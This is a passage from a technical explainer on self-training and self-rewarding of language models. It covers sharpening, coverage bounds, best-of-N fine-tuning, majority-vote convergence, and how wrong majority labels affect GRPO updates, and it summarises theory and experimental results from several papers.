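For example, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the trained model gives the starting model's most likely response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of questions. The definition does not use gold labels.

In the toy model of the restaurant bill, the most likely response is the wrong answer "96", because the probability of the right answer is split between two wordings. A perfectly sharpened version of the model would always answer "96", although the original model was right 54% of the time.

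Huang and colleagues allow for other self-rewards, including the total probability of a final answer, which voting estimates. But their training guarantees cover only the log-probability.

### Why the likeliest response is hard to find

A program can easily score a given response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Finding the highest-scoring response is much harder, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Huang and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even for a simple class of models, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

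The proof turns a graph into a language model. The first tokens assign each node to one of two sides, with every assignment equally likely. The probability of the next token depends on how many edges run between the two sides. The most likely response therefore contains the assignment that has the most edges between the two sides, and finding that assignment is a well-known NP-hard problem. Sampling or scoring a response is still quick.

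A model's most likely response is "hidden knowledge" in a precise sense, because the weights fully determine it but finding it can take an enormous amount of computation. Self-training does some of that search in advance and stores the result in the weights.

Greedy decoding does not always find the most likely answer, $y^*$. In the bill example, it starts with "The", which has probability 0.6, and so never reaches "96". It is guaranteed to find $y^*$ if $y^*$ has more than half of the total probability, because each token of $y^*$ then has a conditional probability above one half. A developer who plans to decode greedily therefore only needs to sharpen the model until $y^*$ has just over 50% of the probability.

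### Coverage and the number of samples

Self-training can reinforce the likeliest response only if sampling finds it. Huang and colleagues measure the difficulty with the coverage coefficient:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right].$$

The fraction is the average number of samples needed to draw $y^*$ once. If the model gives its most likely response probability 0.5 on every question, $C$ is 2. If the probability is 0.001, $C$ is 1,000. To have a 95% chance of drawing that response at least once, 6 samples are enough at 0.5, but about 3,000 are needed at 0.001. A few difficult questions can dominate the average. If the probability is 0.5 on 99% of questions and 0.001 on the other 1%, $C$ is about 12.

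Long responses make good coverage less likely. If each token in a 200-token response has probability 0.97, the whole response has probability 0.0023 and appears about once in 440 samples. In the worst case, $C$ grows exponentially with length. Huang and colleagues therefore also prove versions of their results that need less coverage, for responses that are nearly as likely as the best one.

Their lower bound applies to any algorithm that learns about the starting model only by sampling responses and looking up their probabilities. Let $\Pi$ be the set of models that training could produce, and let $m$ be the number of questions times the number of samples per question. For some sets $\Pi$, giving $y^*$ more than half the probability on all but a share $\epsilon$ of questions takes at least

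$$m \gtrsim \frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,(1+\log(C/\epsilon))}$$

samples, where $\gtrsim$ leaves out a constant factor. A cleverer filter cannot avoid this cost as long as it works from the same samples.

Fine-tuning on the best of $N$ responses comes close to the bound. For each of $n$ questions, the program samples $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest log-probability, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the kept responses. With probability at least $1-\rho$, the result is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened after

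$$m = O\!\left(\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}\right)$$

samples. Raising $C$ from 2 to 1,000 multiplies this figure by 500.

The guarantee comes from adding two kinds of failure:

$$P_x\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x)\mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\rho)}{\delta n} + \frac{C}{N^*}, \qquad N = N^*\log(2/\delta).$$

The term with $n$ covers imperfect learning from a limited number of questions. The term with $N^*$ covers questions on which the model's most likely answer, $y^*$, is too rare to find by sampling. By Markov's inequality, $y^*$ has a probability below $1/N^*$ on at most a fraction $C/N^*$ of questions. On the others, $N$ samples miss it with probability at most $\delta/2$.

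A fixed $N$ wastes samples on easy questions, so Huang and colleagues also analysed an adaptive rule. If the best response so far has probability $p$, the program stops after $\log(2/\delta)/p$ samples, because a more probable response would almost certainly have appeared by then. With $\delta = 0.1$, it stops after 6 samples if the best response has probability 0.5, and after about 3,000 if the best has probability 0.001. The adaptive rule reduces the dependence of the number of samples on the accuracy $\epsilon$ from $1/\epsilon^2$ to $1/\epsilon$.

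None of these formulas gives a realistic estimate of the data required. A network with seven billion 16-bit weights has a $\log|\Pi|$ of about 78 billion, so the guarantee, taken literally, would require at least that many questions. The formulas are more useful for showing how the requirement scales.

The coverage assumption excludes models that spread their probability thinly over many responses. Huang and colleagues argue that coverage is often good in practice, and in their experiments nearly every model produced a correct answer at least once in 50 samples. But that result concerns correct final answers, while $C$ concerns one particular response, which could be rare even when correct answers are common. Poor initial coverage may matter less over many rounds. For a simple class of models, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) derives a bound in which the influence of initial coverage decays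 exponentially.

### Realizability and margin

The guarantee for best-of-$N$ fine-tuning also assumes realizability, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces the distribution of the selected responses. This excludes models too inflexible to become sharp. Huang and colleagues give an example of a model with two-token responses that gives 1 and 2 equal probability as the first token, whatever its weights. After 1, every second token is equally likely, but after 2 the model strongly favours one. The most likely response therefore starts with 2. Training can never raise its probability above 50%, because 1 always remains as likely as 2 to be the first token.

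Large networks are far more flexible than this, but realizability is hard to verify for them. Searching for the best response at inference does not require realizability, because the weights do not have to represent the result.

The reinforcement-learning version maximises the average self-reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far the distribution has moved. The exact solution is

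$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

Tomihari and Sato (2026) study this power distribution in detail in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. A larger exponent $\alpha$, or equivalently a weaker penalty, concentrates more of the model's probability on its most likely answers.

For this version Huang and colleagues need a margin $\gamma$ between the likeliest response and the runner-up:

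$$\pi(y^* \mid x) \ge (1+\gamma)\,\pi(y' \mid x) \quad \text{for every other response } y'.$$

The assumption excludes near-ties. If the top two responses have probabilities 0.400 and 0.399, their log-probabilities differ by only 0.0025, so a model that splits its probability between them earns almost the maximum reward. Making the first response 19 times as likely as the second would take an exponent of about 1,180. With probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, an exponent of 22 is enough. The number of samples in the guarantee grows with $1/\gamma^2$, so the near-tie requires over 3,000 times as many samples as the 0.40 and 0.35 case. The margin must also hold on every question, so a single near-tie can determine $\gamma$ for the whole set.

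Best-of-$N$ fine-tuning needs no margin, because once both responses are in the sample, the program picks the one with the higher score, however small the difference. The reinforcement-learning guarantee also relies on a stronger coverage assumption, which must hold for every model in $\Pi$.

### When exploration can replace coverage

Reinforcement learning may have an advantage when the favourite response is very rare, because it can explore by deliberately trying responses the starting model seldom gives. Huang and colleagues analysed XPO, an algorithm that adds a bonus for exploration, and obtained a guarantee that replaces $C$ with a coefficient measuring how many responses the algorithm has to try before it can predict the scores of the rest.

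Exploration therefore helps when responses share a common structure. Suppose the model scores each response as a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The weights can then be determined from a number of well-chosen responses roughly proportional to $d$, and used to calculate the scores of unsampled responses. For such models, $C$ can grow exponentially with $d$, while the amount of exploration needed grows only polynomially. Exploration has no such advantage if the score of one response gives no information about the score of any other.

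The result still requires realizability, a margin and a limit on how improbable responses can be. It also assumes more access than the lower bound allows, because XPO can look up the probability of any response, not just those it has sampled. Huang and colleagues call the example stylised, since anyone who knew the model's weights could sharpen it by rescaling them. They did not test exploration in their experiments. Even perfect exploration would find only the starting model's most likely response, which may be wrong.

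### When the favourite response is correct

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach rests on a "tacit assumption" that the likeliest response is useful. Tomihari and Sato turned this into a condition that researchers can test. With $u$ again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, accuracy on a question changes with the exponent at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[u] = \text{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}(u, \log \pi).$$

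This is a continuous version of the covariance formula for filtering. Sharpening raises accuracy when correct responses have above-average log-probability and lowers it otherwise. The covariance changes as $\alpha$ grows, so accuracy can rise at first and then fall.

In the bill example the covariance is slightly negative from the start ($-0.014$), and accuracy falls steadily. Raising the probability of each token to the same power, which is what a lower sampling temperature does, has the opposite effect:

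| Exponent | Accuracy, whole responses sharpened | Accuracy, each token sharpened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original model) | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 47% | 68% |
| 4 | 29% | 83% |
| Very large | 0% | 100% |

Sharpening each token favours "The" over "96" because "The" is the likelier first word. Sharpening whole responses gives less weight to "The" because its probability is divided among several continuations. Tomihari and Sato proved that, in general, the power distribution gives less weight than a lower temperature does to tokens that lead to more varied continuations. Lowering the temperature is therefore a different kind of sharpening, not just a way to approximate the power distribution with less compute.

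Real models do better than this invented one. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question from seven models on six tasks in mathematics, logic and science, and kept the response with the highest log-probability. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. Compared with greedy decoding, it improved every model on at least one task and at least one model on every task, but some combinations got worse. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

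Drawing more samples sometimes lowered accuracy. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to weak models whose log-probabilities predicted correctness poorly, and partly to the score, which tends to be higher for short responses. On GSM8K, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct lost accuracy because the selected responses contained too little reasoning. Dividing the score by length, or taking a majority vote, generally gave larger gains.

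They then fine-tuned two models on the selected responses. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to greedy decoding from the original model:

| Model | Task | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi3.5-Mini | MATH | 19.2% ± 2.4 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logic) | 12.5% ± 1.1 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | GSM8K | 1.8% ± 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% ± 5.6 |

These figures probably overstate the typical benefit. The researchers chose combinations that had looked promising at inference and reported the best checkpoint from each training run, which can't be identified when self-training without gold labels. Mistral-7B got worse at first and took about 90% of its training to recover. But the comparison is strict on the trained models in one respect, because they answered with random samples while the original used greedy decoding.

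Tomihari and Sato repeated the test with the power distribution, using an exponent of 4 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Sampling from that distribution exactly is impractical, so they used an approximate method that repeatedly proposes changes to a response and accepts or rejects them. They also fine-tuned the model on such samples for 500 training problems. The results on MATH-500 include a control model with random weights:

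| Model | Sampling | Accuracy | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Standard | 0% | −13.41 |
| Random weights | Power | 0% | −12.37 |
| Original | Standard | 50.8% | −0.316 |
| Original | Low temperature | 68.3% | −0.061 |
| Original | Power | 71.4% | −0.077 |
| Fine-tuned | Standard | 64.3% | −0.089 |
| Fine-tuned | Low temperature | 72.2% | −0.043 |

The random model became more confident without solving any problems, as the theory predicts when probability is unrelated to correctness. For the original model, lowering the temperature alone gained 17.5 points, compared with 20.6 for power sampling. Fine-tuning kept most of the benefit without the heavy computation of power sampling. Higher self-reward did not always mean higher accuracy, since low-temperature responses from the original model had higher self-reward than power samples but were correct less often.

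Tomihari and Sato also created artificial rewards, ranging from ones that rose with the log-probability to ones that fell as it rose. Power sampling raised or lowered each reward roughly in proportion to its covariance with the log-probability. This supports the formula, but not the assumption that correctness has a positive covariance with the log-probability on a new task. They could not rule out that the models had seen the benchmark problems in pretraining, in which case memorised solutions might be the most likely responses.

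### Majority votes converge on one answer

Voting avoids the problem of split wordings, but training on votes leads to a similar result. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. A later theorem by He and colleagues gives a rate for this convergence.

Let $p_k$ be the probability of the majority answer in round $k$. With a reward of 1 for the majority answer, 0 for all others and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the exact solution for one round is

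$$p_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.40, the right answer has 0.35, and many other answers share the remaining 0.25. With $\beta = 1$ and each round solved fully, the probabilities change as follows:

| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | All others |
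|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

A lead of five percentage points is enough for training to make the model give the wrong answer almost every time. The responses that reach this answer keep their relative probabilities, so the model can still write different chains of reasoning that lead to it.

This calculation measures the KL penalty from the latest model in each round. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, every round would have the same exact solution, and the wrong answer's probability would stay at 0.64. A fixed reference copy can therefore limit sharpening, but it cannot change which of the two answers is more likely.

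He et al. assume that the majority answer stays the same in every round and that each update increases its probability, $p_k$. They then state that $p_k$ converges to 1 at the geometric rate $e^{-1/\beta}$, meaning that the remaining probability, $1 - p_k$, is eventually multiplied by about that factor each round. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 0.37.

That rate holds only if training solves each round fully. He and colleagues' theorem describes a single update per round, and their proof represents it as covering a share $\eta$ of the distance to the exact solution. The remaining probability then shrinks by a factor of about

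$$1 - \eta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta}),$$

which equals $e^{-1/\beta}$ only when $\eta = 1$. If each update covers a tenth of the distance, the factor is 0.94, and halving the remaining probability takes about 11 rounds instead of less than one. The assumption that every update helps is also too weak as stated, because ever smaller increases could level off at 0.7. The proof in fact uses the stronger assumption that $\eta$ never falls below some positive minimum.

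The assumption of a stable majority is more doubtful. He and colleagues tested it by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer never changed, and in 50 steps its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5%. But their ordinary runs used only 8 samples per vote. In the example above, the right answer would win a vote of 8 about 44% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. If it won the first round and training solved that round fully, its probability would rise to 0.59 and it would become the most likely answer.

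*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates two sources of error for questions with two possible answers. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may produce a different majority by chance. Taking more samples removes only the second source of error. If the right answer has probability $1/2 - \gamma$, with $\gamma > 0$, a majority vote of $m$ samples gives the wrong label with probability at least $1 - e^{-2m\gamma^2}$, so the error becomes nearly certain as $m$ grows. Without outside labels, it is generally impossible to tell from the model's own votes which questions have this problem.

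*PowerFlow* (2026) removes chance by averaging the reward over all possible votes. The most probable answer then has the highest average reward and keeps its lead. In the example, with 8 sampled answers per vote, the wrong answer has an average reward of about 0.56 and the right one 0.44. One fully solved round raises the probabilities of both answers, to 0.47 and 0.36, and lowers the combined probability of the scattered alternatives. Further rounds still converge on the wrong answer, but more slowly.

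He et al. present sharpening as the common mechanism of all self-rewards computed from the model alone. For rewards other than majority voting, however, they give only a proof sketch. The sketch does not cover self-certainty, because a more probable response does not always have higher self-certainty.

Another of their results is hard to square with a stable majority. They report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% on AIME 2024 with a vote over 1,024 samples, and that single responses averaged 68.1% after TTRL. If training had merely fixed the original majority answer on every question, accuracy could not have exceeded the original vote. Some majorities must have changed from wrong to right. (The benchmark may be mislabelled, since Zuo and colleagues reported only 40.2% for the same model on AIME after TTRL, but the before-and-after comparison makes the same point on any benchmark.)

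### Training on one problem at a time

To see what sharpening does to individual answers, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random problems from MATH-500. The reward was the average log-probability per token rather than a vote, so the runs are closer to Huang and colleagues' theory than to the majority-vote theorem. Each run lasted 100 epochs with eight responses per update.

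Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct on only 3 of the 25 problems, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its answer, but correctness did not change. With so few problems, the true share where correctness changes could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the result fits the theory well.

The three changes fit it too. On the two problems that improved, the highest-scoring sampled response was usually right even while the greedy answer was wrong, which is the kind of hidden knowledge Huang and colleagues describe. On the problem that got worse, the highest-scoring response alternated between right and wrong.

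More surprisingly, training on wrong answers to one problem can improve answers to others. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest-scoring response was mostly wrong and again trained the model on each one separately. In every run, the greedy answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. These were the same two problems that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they were unusually likely to benefit from sharpening. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often training on wrong answers helps with other problems.

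A larger test used 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, all the majority labels were still wrong, yet accuracy had improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another mathematics competition. He and colleagues suggest that such a small dataset changes the model only locally. This might explain why training did little damage, but it does not explain the improvement. The convergence theorem cannot explain it either, because it treats each question in isolation, while every update to a real model changes weights that all questions share.

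## Whether wrong labels cancel or add up

All questions share the same weights, so each training update adds their contributions together. The contributions of wrong labels largely cancel if they push the weights in unrelated directions, but add up if they push in the same direction. A few wrong labels that push the same way can therefore do more harm than many unrelated ones.

### Kinds of label noise

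Researchers usually classify label noise by what makes a wrong label more or less likely. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of methods for training classifiers, describes the simplest case, independent noise. With $c$ classes and noise rate $\tau$, each label stays correct with probability $1-\tau$ and changes to each wrong class with probability $\tau/(c-1)$. A software fault that overwrites one label in ten with a random wrong one would produce this kind of noise.

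Noise can also depend on the true class. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) explains that people who label images online tend to confuse similar classes, so they label a wolf "husky" more often than "teapot". Finally, noise can depend on the individual input $x$, so that the recorded label $\tilde y$ follows a distribution $P(\tilde y \mid x, y)$, where $y$ is the true label. Medical images are the standard example, because doctors misdiagnose unclear scans more often than clear ones.

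Unlike these other kinds of error, coherent errors are defined by their effect on the model. They push its weights in a shared direction across many questions, as when the model leaves out the first item on every restaurant bill. Errors that depend on the input need not be coherent. If a model misreads a digit in one problem and misses a special case in another, the two mistakes have little in common.

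### Why a model's own errors are not independent

In self-training, a model learns from its own errors. A wrong majority label is the answer the model gives most often, so training rewards many of its responses for matching it. Co-training, an older method, relies on two descriptions of each input that are independent given the label, but a model trained on the majority vote of its own answers has no such second description.

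In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how wrong labels affect reinforcement learning. A wrong label that the model never produces has no direct effect, because no response matches it, so every response gets a reward of zero and every advantage is zero. Yang and colleagues call such labels inactive, and call a wrong label active if the model can produce it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems with different shares of wrong labels. The active labels were wrong answers the model had just given. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8% on six maths benchmarks.

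| Share of wrong labels | Accuracy, inactive labels | Accuracy, active labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

With 90% inactive labels, the model still improved by 11 points because it learned from the remaining 80 problems. With 90% active labels, the only kind that majority voting produces, it ended up worse than before training.

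In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own earlier wrong answers. They first cleaned the data, because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels in an existing dataset were acceptable. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong labels than with correct labels, and 9.8 points lower with 100% wrong labels. In what Zhu and Kang call a "confirmation bias loop", the model earned 149% more reward during training on the wrong labels than on correct ones, because it already favoured those answers.

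These results rule out independence in the classical sense, but they do not show whether the errors are coherent, because a model can strongly favor a different mistake on each question.

### The update as a sum over questions

Wilson and colleagues start from the GRPO update for a batch of $B$ questions. Leaving out a constant factor, the update is

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i, \qquad g_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_{ij} \mid x_i),$$

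where $A_{ij}$ is the advantage of response $j$ to question $i$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ is the direction in which changing the weights raises that response's log-probability fastest. Each $g_i$ is a vector with one entry per weight.

Now compare the update from majority labels, $G_{\text{mv}}$, with the update from gold labels on the same responses, $G_{\text{gold}}$. Where the majority is right, both kinds of label give the same $g_i$. The difference between the updates therefore comes only from questions with a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

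$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the shrinkage. If it is 0.2, the model moves 80% as far in the gold direction as it would with gold labels, much as if the learning rate were smaller. The vector $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, and its relative size is $R = \|E_\perp\|/\|G_{\text{gold}}\|$. As long as $\lambda$ is below 1, only misdirection turns the update away from the gold direction, but if $\lambda$ is above 1, the update moves the model backwards along the gold direction.

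Whether misdirection survives in a large batch depends on how vectors add. For $B$ vectors with root-mean-square length $s$ and average pairwise alignment $\rho$,

$$\Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2 = B s^2\,\big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big).$$

Four hundred vectors of length 1 with no shared direction add up to a vector of length 20, the square root of 400. If their alignment is only 0.02, the total has length 60. As the batch size $B$ increases, the length of the sum grows with $\sqrt{B}$ if the vectors share no direction, and eventually with $B$ if they do.

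Suppose a share $q$ of the questions have wrong majority labels. Let $s_e$ and $\rho_e$ be the length and alignment of their errors at right angles to the gold update, and $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ those of the gold gradients. Applying the formula to both sums gives

$$R^2 = q\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(qB-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

If $\rho_e$ is zero and $\rho_g$ is positive, $R$ goes to zero as the batch grows, regardless of the share of wrong labels. If $\rho_e$ is positive, $R$ approaches a floor of $q\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$. The table shows $R$ for an invented case in which 40% of the labels are wrong, errors and gold gradients have the same length, and the gold gradients have an alignment of 0.02.

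| Questions in the batch | Incoherent errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Coherent errors ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

### Random flips

In the simplest case, a faulty program flips each gold reward with some probability, say 0.3, independently of everything else. A right answer then has an expected reward of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4. In the group of eight responses with five right answers, subtracting the mean from the unflipped rewards gives $+0.375$ for each right answer and $-0.625$ for each wrong one. After flipping, the expected values are $+0.15$ and $-0.25$, which are 0.4 times as large.

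The same holds for every question, so the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to 0.4 of its size. In general, the expected update is multiplied by one minus twice the flip rate, which reaches zero at a flip rate of 50%. The result is exact when the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation, but this changed the estimated agreement between majority-vote and gold updates by at most 0.01 in Wilson and colleagues' comparisons.

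Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, cover unequal error rates. If a checker accepts a share $f_+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $f_-$ of right ones, the factor is

$$J = 1 - f_+ - f_-.$$

A checker that accepts 50% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has $J = 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$, the same as a checker that has 30% of its verdicts flipped at random. In the paper's model, accuracy rises if $J$ is positive, drifts if it is zero and falls if it is negative. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained to write Python code under artificial noise, accuracy switched between rising and falling around $J = 0$, as predicted.

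Experiments only partly support the idea that random noise merely slows learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where the formula predicts only slower progress. At the same value of $J$, accepting wrong answers also did more damage than rejecting right ones.

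The idea that wrong labels cancel predates language-model training. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) proposed that updates from randomly mislabelled examples roughly cancel within a batch, which makes the batch act like a smaller one. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reported that correctly labelled examples have better-aligned gradients than mislabelled ones, so a network learns the correctly labelled ones first. But random labels cancel almost by construction. Wilson and colleagues' contribution was to measure whether the errors in majority votes cancel too.

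### What the measurements show

They sampled 16 responses per question from five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and stored a compressed gradient for each response. They could then use these gradients to compute the update that any reward would have produced from the same responses.

They compared updates by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Two gold updates from different questions are themselves far from parallel, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. Wilson and colleagues therefore divided the questions into random halves and computed a corrected cosine,

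$$c = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}},$$

where $X$ compares majority vote on one half with gold labels on the other, $Y$ compares gold with gold, and $Z$ compares majority vote with majority vote. The result estimates how well the two updates would agree in an unlimited batch. It can come out slightly above 1 by chance.

| Model | Gold with gold | Majority vote with gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
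| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

The estimates are all very close to 1, but the intervals for the Llama models are wide. A cosine of 0.921 is an angle of 23 degrees. In a finite batch, the updates also differ more than the corrected estimates imply. For the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base, the uncorrected cosine on the same questions was 0.927, an angle of 22 degrees.

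The alignment of individual errors supports the same conclusion. For Qwen3-4B-Base, gold gradients had an average pairwise cosine of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The majority-vote errors had average cosines of 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a random reward.

A wrong label also has surprisingly little influence on the model's output for its own question. In a batch of 64 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In Qwen3-4B-Base's first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The update from the whole batch still raised the expected gold reward on an estimated 82% of them, based on the gradients.

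This may explain why He and colleagues saw improvement after training only on problems where the majority answer was wrong. On such problems, the gradients from majority labels had an average pairwise cosine of 0.0093, so they shared a direction. The differences between these gradients and those from gold labels had almost no shared direction, so the common part must have been much the same with either kind of label. Wilson and colleagues do not identify what the model learns from this common part. It may partly be learning to state answers in the expected form, because Zhu and Kang found that training entirely on wrong labels did about as well as rewarding the format alone.

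Wilson and colleagues corrupted gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their structure. They flipped rewards either at random or, for the same share, by length, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as correct.

| Share of rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, length rule |
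|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random flips left the update's direction intact, while the length rule steadily turned it away from the gold direction, eventually by more than 90 degrees. This is strong evidence that the structure of the errors matters, but their alignment alone does not determine the damage. A separately trained reward model had more strongly aligned errors (0.054) than the length rule at 20% (0.043), yet its corrected cosine was 0.982. The damage also depends on the size of the errors and whether they point against the gold update.

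### Where the result may not hold

All of these measurements come from mathematics problems with short final answers, where mistakes are often scattered. The main comparison also excludes questions on which every response earned the same gold reward, which left 164 of the 256 questions in Qwen3-4B-Base's first batch. The excluded questions include those on which every response was wrong, where gold labels contribute nothing but a majority vote can still reward a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues restored all the excluded questions, the corrected cosine was 0.985, with an interval from 0.940 to 1.073. Relative misdirection in the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75, so excluding them had made ordinary updates look considerably less misdirected.

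Two training runs can also end in different places even if their updates agree at a single step. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 26 steps with majority-vote labels and, in a separate run, with gold labels. At step 20, the majority-vote update still had 98% of the gold component and pointed about 14 degrees away from the gold update. But by then, the accuracy of a vote over 64 responses on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority-vote labels, compared with 84.5% with gold labels. The gap was smaller for single responses, whose accuracy rose by 23.7 points with majority-vote labels and 26.2 points with gold labels. In a separate comparison after 10 steps, doubling the majority-vote batch did not clearly close the gap.

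One possible reason is that errors from successive steps were slightly aligned. Their average cosine similarity was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold updates. Over nine steps, their sum grew a little faster than the sum of unrelated errors would. A shared bias too small to notice in one batch could therefore grow over a long run.

The training run did show that training on some questions can correct answers to others. Of 66 difficult MATH-500 problems whose majority answer was wrong before training, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 steps, although the model had not trained on these problems. That is 20%, compared with about 7% from resampling alone. Only 3 of the 68 majority answers that were initially correct became wrong.

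Results may be worse when a model trains repeatedly on the same question. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct during TTRL on MATH-500. Among problems that ended with a wrong majority, the right answer won about 58% of votes at the start and almost none in the last third of training. Some decline is guaranteed because these problems were chosen by their final outcome, but the paper also reports that a problem rarely recovered once a wrong consensus had formed. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh, varied questions for this reason. They also found that labels must come from the current model. Labels from the original model were almost as accurate but delivered only 63% of the gold component at step 20.

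Yang and colleagues provide independent evidence that training on some questions improves answers to others, at least for a while. With half the labels wrong, the majority answers to correctly and wrongly labelled questions improved at a similar rate early in training, and then the mislabelled questions fell behind. They attribute the early gains to gradients shared between questions and prove that right answers become more likely if the share of wrong labels is low enough. But the proof assumes that the right answer starts out more probable than the wrong label, which is normally false when the wrong label is the model's own majority answer.

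The effect also varies between models and subjects. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced some gold labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Most models tolerated this on up to 30% of the questions. In mathematics and science, Qwen models tolerated up to 70%, while Llama models got worse at 50%. A Qwen model also got worse at 50% on graph puzzles.

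When Rahman and colleagues used majority votes for every label, only a Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not, even though Wilson and colleagues had measured its corrected cosine at 0.997. But Zhao and colleagues, also using majority-vote labels, raised the same Llama model's average on two maths benchmarks from 56.2% to 59.1%. Still, near-perfect agreement at the start seems to be a poor predictor of how a long run will go.

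### When errors are likely to be shared

Common misconceptions are a danger because adding more models to a vote may do little to correct them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such agreement was stronger among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

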